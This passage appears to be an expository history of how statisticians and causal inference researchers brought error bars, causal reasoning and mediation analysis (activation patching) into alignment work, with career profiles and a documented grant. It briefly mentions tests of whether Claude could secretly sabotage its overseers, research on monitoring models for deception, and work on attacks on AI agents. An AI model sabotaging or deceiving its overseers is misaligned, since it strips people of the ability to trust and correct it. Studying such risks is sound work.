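# How statisticians and causal inference researchers entered empirical alignment work

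## Two ways of doing empirical research

Empirical alignment work uses experiments to study whether AI models behave as their developers intend, and why they behave as they do. It developed within machine learning, where researchers judge methods mostly by their scores on shared tests. Since about 2020, people trained in statistics and causal inference have brought different research practices to the same questions, including a different standard for what counts as a finding. Some researchers already working on alignment have adopted these practices.

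Interpretability, one branch of the work, explains a model's behaviour by its internal computation. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. A researcher might record the activations while a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, compare them with the activations on harmless requests, and then alter some of them to see whether the model stops refusing. Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, mostly without examining its internal computation. HumanEval, for instance, is a set of 164 Python programming problems, and a model's score is the share it solves.

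### What a statistician asks about a score

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, that score 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval, a gap of about five of its 164 problems. Miller notes that industry practice is to print the best score in bold, often without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

A statistician would first want to know the study's estimand, which is the exact quantity it sets out to learn. Hardly anyone cares about these 164 problems for their own sake, so Miller's estimand is the average score over a vast, unseen population of similar problems. If it were only the share of these 164 that Dreadnought solved, the answer would be 86.7% and there would be nothing left to infer. Miller assumes that the 164 are a random draw from the larger population. Everything that follows depends on this assumption, which is generous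 because the population is hypothetical.

If we grant this, the score is an estimate with a margin of error. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. For right-or-wrong questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. That gives 2.9 percentage points for Galleon and 2.7 for Dreadnought. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so Galleon's runs from about 78% to 89%. The 95% describes the procedure, which over many repeated samples produces intervals that contain the true value 95 times in 100.

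To compare the models, the statistician starts with a null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test tries to reject. Here, it is that the two models are equally good. The gap of 3.1 points has a standard error of about 4 points, found by squaring the two models' standard errors, adding the squares and taking the square root. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. It is about 0.43, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. This does not show that the models are equal, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from Dreadnought trailing by nearly 5 points to leading by nearly 11. The test the models took is too short to tell whether one is better. Comparing their results problem by problem would usually narrow that range.

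Statisticians also disagree about null-hypothesis tests. In *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, Williams (2026) says that researchers often compare models poorly, but also cites well-known problems with the tests and recommends Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the hypotheses themselves.

Running more tests makes it more likely that a chance result will be mistaken for a discovery. Suppose a team compares two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks and calls any p-value below 0.05 a win. The chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance back to about 5%, but real, modest effects then fail the test too. The problem is much larger in interpretability.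 A researcher who checks 10,000 neurons for a link with refusal should expect about 500 to pass the 0.05 threshold even if none is linked.

Stating assumptions correctly can be harder than it sounds. *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a forum post of advice for interpretability researchers, lists normally distributed data among the conditions for a Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A reader objected that the correlation itself needs only finite variances. Normality matters for the standard tests and confidence intervals that people use with it.

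### Confounding, intervention and Pearl's three levels

Even a very small p-value does not establish a cause on its own. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that is nearly always present when a model refuses a request and nearly always absent when it complies. The pattern may produce the refusal, or an earlier layer may have detected something else, such as alarming vocabulary in the prompt, that produces both. Such a common cause is called a confounder, and more data of the same sort will not reveal it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) work through this case in their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

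Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with such problems. One of its basic concepts is the potential outcome. Each prompt has two potential outcomes: what the model would do with the pattern switched on, Y(1), and what it would do with the pattern switched off, Y(0). The causal effect for that prompt is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of those differences over all prompts. In medicine nobody observes both outcomes, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the drug at random. The two groups then differ only by luck in everything else, so the gap between their averages estimates the average effect.

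The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two kinds of evidence. If h is the activations at some layer and y is refusal, then p(y | h) is the probability of refusal among prompts where the researcher *sees* h, and p(y | do(h := h̃)) is the probability of refusal when the researcher *sets* the activations to a chosen value h̃ and leaves the rest of the computation alone. If alarming vocabulary separately caused both the pattern and the refusals, the model might refuse 95% of the prompts that show the pattern, yet inserting the pattern into harmless prompts would not change the refusal rate.

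Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi and colleagues spell out what each one permits a researcher to claim about refusal.

At the level of association, a researcher asks whether the activations predict refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal is readable from this layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it.

At the level of intervention, the researcher compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that changing these activations changes refusal under the test conditions. It does not show whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or whether the effect would hold under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse).

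Questions at the counterfactual level concern a single case. For example, if a prompt x₀ jailbroke the model, we can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer covers only that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the network's parts fit together.

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next. Assuming that it does is a common mistake in interpretability, and it has practical consequences. A classifier may detect a concept in a model's activations with high accuracy, yet pushing the activations along the direction the classifier uses may not reliably change the model's behaviour. Even evidence from the right level may fit several explanations, which is the problem of identifiability.

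### Benchmark culture and its defence

Machine learning made a lot of progress with very little of this apparatus. Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the training set, and rank the resulting models on the test set. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe how this procedure caught on after David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for public use. The change came somewhat later in language technology. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers recalled a small community funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which demanded little in return. A demonstration succeeded if it astonished colleagues. Benchmarks became the norm around the turn of the century, as the field grew too large for everyone to know everyone.

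The statistician Leo Breiman made one of the best-known arguments for judging models by prediction. He had spent thirteen years as a consultant before he joined the Berkeley statistics department in 1980. One of his projects was to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. He fitted a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) to 25,000 compounds of known structure and tested it on another 5,000, where it was right about 95% of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked what the model for the data was.

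*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) described the two sides of that exchange as two cultures. Statisticians in the data modelling culture, 98% of the field by Breiman's estimate, assume a formula by which nature produced the data, fit it, and draw conclusions from it. Researchers in the algorithmic culture treat nature as a black box and judge a method only by how well it predicts cases it has not seen. Breiman complained that his colleagues drew conclusions about the formula but seldom checked whether it resembled nature. He cited a study of faculty salaries in which a gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the data could answer the question or whether a linear model suited the data. He advised getting accurate predictions first and then trying to understand why they work, the step that interpretability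 research takes up.

Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalled that he had read the essay differently when it appeared. He thought Breiman was distinguishing models that describe data from causal models, which describe the process that generates the data. On that reading, the essay leaves a third kind of work undone, because a model can predict well without representing causes.

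The speed of machine learning depends on more than prediction. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, credits three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on challenge problems. He defines a challenge as having a public dataset, a numerical measure of success, enrolled competitors and a public leaderboard; others call this the common task method. With all three practices in place, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and post the result. Donoho suggests that these practices would have produced striking progress even without deep learning. That is a guess, though he can point to decades of earlier challenges in which other methods improved in the same way.

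Textbook statistics holds that a test set should stay locked away, because people who repeatedly check their progress against it will end up fitting its quirks. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets online and competed on them for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much this had distorted results on two image-recognition benchmarks by building new test sets in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that had gained on the old test sets gained even more on the new ones, so the progress from nearly a decade of competition was not just overfitting. Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", argues more generally in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that model rankings carry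 over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while absolute scores do not.

Some researchers see the statistician's toolkit as a threat. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht argues that nothing would have been built if machine learning had obeyed classical inferential statistics, such as significance tests and error bars. He thinks systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and that readers who doubt a result can run the code. The only requirement he proposes is that code, data and models be open. He was replying to the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who wondered in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) why some machine learning researchers dismiss attempts to report uncertainty when others fear an evaluation crisis like the replication crisis in social science. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*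 (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman suspected that the quarrel was partly about framing, that is, whether language models "need" statistics or would merely benefit from it.

Recht has a good point about systematic error. The HumanEval interval above covers only the chance variation from sampling problems. If the problems are a poor guide to real programming, the interval will be wrong however narrow it is. His remedy suits some questions better than others. Running the code again reproduces a five-problem lead but doesn't show whether it would hold on other problems. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) collects evidence that the choice of test set, or the random numbers used to start training, can change results by more than the gains that papers report.

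The defence based on stable rankings has also weakened, for reasons Hardt himself lists. Language models train on much of the web, so nobody outside the developer can be sure what a model's training data included, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Leaderboards now average many tasks, and adding a weak model to a leaderboard can change the order of the top models.

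Alignment adds a difficulty because many of its questions are about absolute rates. A developer who wants to know how often a model will help with a dangerous request learns little from hearing that it does so less often than a rival, and the absolute number is the part of a benchmark result least likely to hold in other settings. The benchmark also needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. For example, refusing a particular set of 500 prompts may not be a fair measure of safety. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats construct validity as a central requirement for model evaluation. The common task method is even harder to apply in interpretability, where no answer key lists what each part of a network really does.

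### Why a neural network is an unusual subject

An epidemiologist sees a handful of variables, can alter few of them, and can't observe how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment. Much of the work in causal inference has gone into coping with that last limit. Someone running a neural network on their own machine can record every activation exactly, overwrite any of them, and run the same prompt again with everything else unchanged, so they can observe both potential outcomes.

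Statistics is still needed because the prompts are only a sample, and an effect found on them may vanish on others. Researchers have removed part of a network, seen a behaviour disappear on the test prompts, and then found that the result was brittle on different ones. Networks also have too many parts for anyone to test every combination. The hardest problem is working out what the numbers inside a network represent. Rerunning the network with certain numbers changed shows what effect the change has, but Joshi and colleagues point out that such interventions cannot by themselves establish whether those numbers represent "harmful request", "alarming vocabulary" or something for which people have no word.

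The luxury is also limited to people who have the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Recht and Hullman, who disagree about error bars, both complain that many leading language models are proprietary. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's model can vary and repeat those prompts, but they can't record or change the model's activations.

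## Who moved into alignment work, and by what routes

A statistical method can enter alignment research through an expert who changes fields, or through an alignment researcher who borrows it from a textbook or a colleague. The resulting papers may look alike, but an expert who has joined the field can later notice when others misapply the method.

Daniel Nevo, a biostatistician at Tel Aviv University, contributed to alignment work without leaving his field. In 2017 he published on how to estimate the mediation proportion, the share of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Three years later he and six co-authors, several of them specialists in language processing, used the same branch of statistics to study gender bias inside language models. His curriculum vitae (Nevo, 2023) lists 41 published papers, and that is the only one about language models. Most of the others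 are medical, on subjects such as antibiotic resistance and colorectal cancer.

Some people who now use statistical methods in alignment trained in other fields. Cozmin Ududec, who heads the science of evaluation at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, wrote his physics doctorate on the foundations of quantum theory and then worked on electricity grids. According to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, he is interested in statistical models that relate a language model's performance to the features of the model and the task.

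Job titles can also wrongly suggest that a researcher came from statistics. Jacob Steinhardt is an associate professor in Berkeley's statistics department, but his doctorate is in computer science, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025). In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which LawZero describes in *Jacob Steinhardt* as the field's foundational research roadmap, so he helped set up the field rather than entering it from statistics.

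Owain Evans also entered the field early. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a philosophy PhD at MIT and two years on its Probabilistic Computing Project before he joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2015. His papers from that time are about inferring what people want from what they do, while allowing for their ignorance and inconsistency. Probabilistic modelling was therefore used in alignment work well before 2020.

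### Supervisors and co-authors

Claudia Shi's doctoral thesis spans her move from causal inference to alignment. She studied computer science at Columbia under David Blei, who is known for his work on probabilistic modelling. *Methods for Measurement and Inference in Large-scale Systems* (Shi, 2025) starts with a standard problem in policy research. Suppose a state raises its cigarette tax and a researcher wants to know how much people there would have smoked otherwise. The synthetic control method looks for a weighted average of other states' smoking rates that tracked this state's rate before the increase, then uses that average after the increase as the estimate. This works only if such an average describes what the state would have done without the increase. Shi derives conditions under which it does and bounds the error when it does not. *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions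 in Synthetic Control* (Nazaret, Shi and Blei, 2024) addresses the same error.

The rest of the thesis is about language models. Shi connects the two subjects because in both, nobody can directly observe the quantity of interest, whether it is the smoking rate without the tax or what a model has learned. For one chapter, she adapted survey methods to language models and presented 28 of them with moral choices. FAR AI, a non-profit alignment laboratory, describes the survey on its profile page *Claudia Shi*. The models tended to agree with people in clear-cut scenarios. In ambiguous ones, most were uncertain, although a few large proprietary models shared definite preferences. Another chapter applies hypothesis tests to circuits, the small parts of a network said to carry out particular tasks.

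According to the same profile, she aims to use insights from causality and machine learning to approach alignment problems. In a 2023 paper, she and her co-authors studied filters meant to keep toxic text out of a language model's output. Such a filter may fail when users' prompts produce text unlike the text it was trained on. They recast the problem as finding a predictor that stays valid across different environments, an idea with roots in causal inference. Shi has since joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

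FAR AI also connected her with people who already worked on interpretability. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Adrià Garriga-Alonso, then a scientist at FAR AI, as a co-author of a 2024 paper led by Shi. He had come from Bayesian statistics himself. His doctoral work at Cambridge used Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole functions, and Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights. It is hard to say when he moved into alignment, because his Cambridge student page already listed value alignment as an interest and, according to FAR AI's profile *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he co-organised a workshop on safe machine learning in 2019. He then worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, another alignment laboratory, before joining FAR AI.

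Victor Veitch, who teaches statistics and data science at the University of Chicago and also does research at Google, has brought students with him into alignment work. His Chicago page lists a doctorate in statistics from Toronto, an award for the best statistics thesis in Canada, and a postdoctoral post with Blei's group at Columbia. *Victor Veitch*, a profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on catastrophic risks from AI, gives his reasons for working on safety. He thinks strong AI is plausible in the near term and would affect the rest of human history. He also says that safety leads to problems of fundamental importance for machine learning, which presumably makes the move easier for an academic who has to publish.

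His students took different paths to the same subject. David Reber's early publications concern the stability of dynamical systems. He now calls himself an "AI Safety researcher, effective altruist". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has steered many people towards AI safety. Reber uses causal inference to study what it means to locate a human concept inside a language model, and how to check such a claim. He hopes this work will help to monitor models for deception. Zihao Wang entered the subject directly, writing his statistics doctorate on alignment and interpretability. According to his *About me* page, he now works on evaluation and further training of language models at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

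Researchers at Oxford have moved from statistics into alignment work and from alignment work into statistics. Lorenzo Pacchiardi took a doctorate there on Bayesian inference for simulators, using ideas from weather forecasting, and then evaluated language models with Evans, according to LCFI's *Lorenzo Pacchiardi*. Ole Jorgensen designed tests of dangerous capabilities at the AI Security Institute and then, according to the University of Oxford's *Ole Jorgensen*, began a doctorate in statistics while working part-time at the institute. He wants to use experimental design to make assessments of language models cheaper and more accurate.

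Some people start working on interpretability without a stated interest in alignment. Feldman has a master's degree in economics and worked in industry as a data scientist for more than a decade before starting a PhD at the Hebrew University on causal inference and interpretability. He writes about making language models easier to interpret and better at their tasks.

### Hiring by companies and governments

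Evan Miller, who wrote the paper on error bars that uses the imaginary models Galleon and Dreadnought, came from the statistics of online experiments. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and compares how the two groups respond. Miller has written many articles on the statistics of these tests, including "How Not To Run An A/B Test", and built calculators for working out how many visitors a test needs. On his site's index page, *Writing*, he mentions a physics degree, a few years in an economics PhD programme and a job as a statistics engineer at Eppo, which sells software for running experiments. Anthropic then hired him.

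The same page has a heading for artificial intelligence, but Miller files his paper on error bars under A/B testing. Comparing two models on a benchmark is very similar to A/B testing, with questions in place of visitors. It is somewhat easier, because both models can answer every question, while a visitor normally sees only one version of a web page.

David Duvenaud wrote his Cambridge thesis on Gaussian processes and built probabilistic models for more than a decade before moving into AI safety. According to his CV, he led a team of five at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024 that built evaluations to meet commitments in the company's safety policy. He has since returned to the University of Toronto, where he works on the governance of advanced AI, evaluation and catastrophic risk.

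A job inside a company can also give researchers access they would otherwise lack. On his home page, Duvenaud describes tests of whether Claude, Anthropic's model, could secretly sabotage the work of the people overseeing it. He also co-wrote a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which outsiders cannot ordinarily get. The study found severe risks to users' autonomy in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, an absolute rate from real use that no leaderboard provides. Little of this work relies on Gaussian processes, though. Duvenaud brought general experience with uncertainty and experiments to Anthropic more than a particular method.

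Yarin Gal, who did some of the early work on modern Bayesian deep learning, entered alignment work through government. Bayesian deep learning aims to show when a neural network's output is uncertain. According to his page on the website of OATML, his Oxford research group, he was a research director at the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, where he founded the Safeguards team, and now advises the AI Security Institute. He kept his professorship, and his group still publishes Bayesian work, including a recent method that uses a model's uncertainty to choose which human judgements to collect when training a language model. The group's newer papers also cover attacks on AI agents and ways to make models resist tampering, where the Bayesian element is much less obvious.

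These careers overlap a good deal. Veitch and Shi both worked with Blei. At Cambridge, Zoubin Ghahramani supervised Gal and co-supervised Duvenaud with Carl Rasmussen, who later supervised Garriga-Alonso. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR AI, also worked with Ghahramani, according to the Foresight Institute's *Mentor Adam Gleave*. The careers are therefore clustered data, not fully independent evidence. The sample is also skewed towards people who publish and keep web pages, so it may miss someone who tried alignment for a year and returned to medical statistics. Individual careers can show that a route exists, and sometimes what a person brought to alignment from earlier work, but only a survey of the whole field could show how many people have taken that route or whether statisticians are now more common in alignment than physicists.

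### Fellowships and grants

Zhijing Jin has received support from safety funders since her doctorate. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute awarded her a PhD fellowship for work that connected language processing with causality. One of her supervisors was Bernhard Schölkopf, a leading researcher on causal inference in machine learning. The institute's biography of her from that time, *Zhijing Jin*, describes causal work on making language models robust and explainable as part of "inner alignment". That term usually means making sure that a trained system pursues the objective it was given. Robustness and explainability fit this definition only loosely, so at first the description of her research may have changed more than the research itself.

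Zhijing Jin's research later shifted, and her recent papers cover the internal mechanisms of language models, defences against attacks on them, and the behaviour of groups of AI agents. She is now an assistant professor at Toronto. A philanthropic foundation's safety programme gave her another grant for a project that tries to tell when a model reasons and when it merely repeats something it has memorised (Schmidt Sciences, *Zhijing Jin*).

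The reasons researchers give to such funders should be read with some caution. The Future of Life Institute asks the academics it profiles why they care about "AI Existential Safety", and their answers are similar. Veitch wants to do work with "the greatest impact on human wellbeing". Laurence Aitchison, a Bayesian statistician and machine learning researcher at Bristol, says in his profile that he prefers work that "maximizes human wellbeing". Both may be sincere, but they were writing for an organisation that funds research on existential safety.

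Funders also try to spread the methods by teaching. Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* describes a five-month fellowship on AI evaluation that combined statistics with psychometrics (the science of mental testing) and hosted speakers from government institutes, companies and alignment laboratories. It is harder to know whether teaching recruits anyone. An early grant report published by the Future of Life Institute describes a textbook on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The book was meant for readers with a background only in mathematics and programming, but the report gives only anecdotal evidence that such material draws people into AI safety.

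### The Manifund grant to Aitchison and Ivanova

Aitchison applied for a small grant with Desi Ivanova, a statistician at Oxford, through Manifund, where researchers post proposals and donors choose which to fund. The grant is unusually well documented because the applicants, the funder and the person who recommended it discussed it on the same public web page.

Aitchison had used Bayesian inference to model the COVID-19 epidemic and to study the theory of very wide neural networks. He then moved to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. He also works on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and aims to make them detect when they have too little data to score an answer reliably. He has kept up his other research. The University of Bristol's *Dr Laurence Aitchison* shows him leading a project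 on extreme rainfall and floods until 2028, and supervising theses on subjects as far from alignment as synapses.

Ivanova spent four years in finance, at UBS and Goldman Sachs, before doing a doctorate at Oxford on Bayesian experimental design, which works out what measurement to take next in order to learn the most. Her collaborators included Tom Rainforth, who now supervises Jorgensen. The University of Oxford page *Dr Desi R. Ivanova* lists evaluating language models and measuring their uncertainty as her main current interests.

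In their proposal, the applicants called the evaluation of language models "a mess", partly because researchers usually leave out error bars, but they doubted that error bars alone would change much. A benchmark score is not itself a capability, and most benchmarks draw on several at once. To solve the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, for example, a model has to understand the wording and get the arithmetic right.

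They proposed to treat capabilities as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain patterns in observed data. The data would be a large table showing which language models answered which questions correctly. A model that lacks a capability should do badly on every question that needs it, so questions that the same models tend to miss probably need the same capability. A Bayesian hierarchical model (one in which related groups of data share information) would use these correlations to infer a set of capabilities, the few that each question needs, and the ones that each language model has, along with the uncertainty in these estimates. Ivanova had built similar models at Goldman Sachs, using hidden factors to explain why the prices of many assets move together.

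Questions might be correlated because they need the same skill, are worded similarly, or appeared in the same training data, and the correlations alone don't show which. Aitchison planned to interpret the factors after fitting the model, and hoped that some would reveal contamination, where a language model has seen the test questions in training.

The applicants asked for at least $18,500, all for computing. Of this, $7,500 would pay for queries to commercial models, $6,000 for fitting the statistical model and $5,000 for running open models. Another $13,500 would allow a larger version.

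The recommendation came from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, had invited people with ideas for evaluation projects to fill in a form, and he ranked this project second among the replies. He did not know either applicant personally, but they were clearly more experienced than the average participant in MATS. Other funding already covered their salaries, so a small grant could pay for the runs most likely to produce something interesting. He thought that, at worst, the method would be too hard to get working or no better than simpler analysis.

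Hobbhahn also argued that funders should support academics in this area more often, because the science of evaluation often doesn't require access to the largest models, ordinary research skills carry over, and everyone who runs evaluations can use the results. He was surprised that this support wasn't more common. His argument is good for work on public benchmark results, but weaker for questions that require a model's weights or a company's usage data.

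Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, provided the minimum of $18,500. He agreed that current statistical practice was sloppy and thought there were probably easy improvements to make. He also wrote that he did not know the statistical theory well enough to judge whether this was the right method, and was relying largely on Hobbhahn.

Nanda mainly doubted that people would adopt the method: "A method is only useful if people actually use it". He expected evaluators to avoid anything highly technical unless it came with good software, clear explanations and compelling evidence that it helped. He also worried about the cost of data and who would label each question with the capabilities it required.

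Aitchison replied that nobody would need to label the questions, since the model would infer the capabilities itself. To save money, he and Ivanova were working with the benchmarking team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and already had extensive results. He listed several possible uses for the method, from forecasting capabilities to finding a smaller set of benchmarks that would be nearly as informative, and was "pretty sure" at least one would catch on. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought the experiment was worth running even if the developers of leading models never adopted the method, because it might improve scientific understanding of what a capability is.

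The project's outcome is unclear. About a year and a half later, a commenter on the Manifund page asked whether there were any results, and nobody has replied. In 2025 Aitchison and Ivanova published a paper with Sam Bowyer, listed in ML Anthology's *Aitchison, Laurence*. It warns against using the usual error-bar formula on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Aitchison had promised Nanda better estimates of uncertainty as one use of the project, but the paper is not the map of capabilities that Aitchison and Ivanova had proposed, and it may be unrelated to the grant.

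## Mediation analysis becomes activation patching

Epidemiologists use mediation analysis to study how an exposure causes a disease. The method tries to measure the part of the effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In 2020 Daniel Nevo and his co-authors applied it to the inside of a language model. The basic operation, which interpretability researchers now call activation patching, is to replace an internal value of a network with the value it has on another input and see how the output changes.

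### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A manufacturer that could remove the side effect would want to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin.

Let Y(d, a) be a patient's outcome with drug status d (1 if treated, 0 if not) and aspirin dose a. Let A(1) and A(0) be the doses that the patient would choose with and without the drug. Pearl's definitions are averages over patients, written E:

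- The total effect is E[Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))]. It includes whatever the aspirin does.
- The natural direct effect is E[Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0))]. Patients take the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is E[Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0))]. Patients go without the drug, but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

The problem is mixed terms such as Y(0, A(1)). A doctor can only learn what dose a patient would take on the drug by giving them the drug, and then they are no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already shown that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. They also showed that the most common method, adjusting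 for the mediator, can be biased.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four assumptions that together make the effects estimable. Three of them rule out unmeasured common causes of any two of the drug, the aspirin and the outcome. Randomising both the drug and the aspirin would satisfy these. The fourth, cross-world independence, requires that among patients with the same measured characteristics, the dose a patient would choose under one treatment tells us nothing about how they would fare under the other treatment at any given dose. No physical experiment can ensure this, because it relates two situations that cannot both happen to the same patient.

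Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a practical example in which the fourth assumption fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still describes cross-world assumptions as controversial and reviews ways to study pathways without them.

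### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used a change to a sentence as the treatment and a part of the network as the mediator. They studied GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. The outcome was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, which here is 3.1/22.4, or 0.14. An unbiased model would score 1.

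The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man". The probabilities become 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", so the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To find a neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues ran the model on the "man" sentence and recorded the neuron's value. They then ran the "nurse" sentence with the neuron set to that value and everything before it unchanged. To find the direct effect, they ran the "man" sentence while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

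In an invented example, the ratio is 0.2 on the original prompt and 5 on the changed one, so the total effect is 5/0.2 − 1 = 24. If patching one neuron's activation into the run on the original prompt raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5, about 2% of the total.

The team combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version. It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias comes from training. Patching the most influential 4% of neurons had as much effect as patching them all, and more than half of those neurons were in the model's initial representation of the words or its first layer.

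Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. They used longer prompts for these, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and patching ten of them matched the effect of patching all 144. The first six heads the search picked were all in two neighbouring layers near the middle of the network.

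### Which assumptions became unnecessary

In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one reviewer complained, as a statistician might, that the paper did not state the assumptions of mediation analysis, such as the absence of unmeasured confounding between mediator and outcome. The reviewer suspected that connections which carry information past a layer might violate these assumptions, but recommended acceptance after reading the authors' reply.

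Confounders that influence both the mediator and the outcome are a serious problem for mediation analysis in studies of patients. Neural networks have them too, because earlier layers influence both a given neuron and the output. But activation patching sets the neuron's value directly and leaves those layers unchanged, so they cannot distort the comparison.

Researchers also don't need the cross-world assumption, because they can compute the mixed outcomes by rerunning the network. Vig and colleagues note this advantage in a longer version of their study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020).

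The prompts are only a sample, though, and another reviewer doubted that results from such simple templates would hold for sentences with more complex structure. The researcher also has to decide what to change in the input, which part of the network to patch and how to score the output.

### From pronouns to facts and circuits

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same analysis to find where GPT-2 XL, the largest version, recalls facts. They called their procedure causal tracing, and it takes three runs:

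1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put one clean activation back.

The indirect effect is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second run and the third. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of a single middle layer, at the last word or word fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this seemed to come from the feed-forward modules, the part of each layer that processes each word separately. Their contribution at that position peaked at 6.6 points, compared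 with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject. To test this, they built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such module so that the model, for example, places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, 99.8% of the edits produced the new answer.

Wang and colleagues used patching to trace a whole circuit in GPT-2 small. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Some attention heads in the circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

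By then, researchers often used the method without its statistical vocabulary. In his lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger traces the method's development from Robins and Greenland through Pearl to Vig and Meng. He includes circuit papers under causal mediation, but lists them separately from the papers that explicitly use its framework.

### The corrupted input and the metric

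The result of activation patching, like that of a drug trial, depends on the comparison. A drug may do much better than a placebo but no better than an older drug. Researchers have chosen different comparisons for patching. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, while others replaced it with a similar one, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum.

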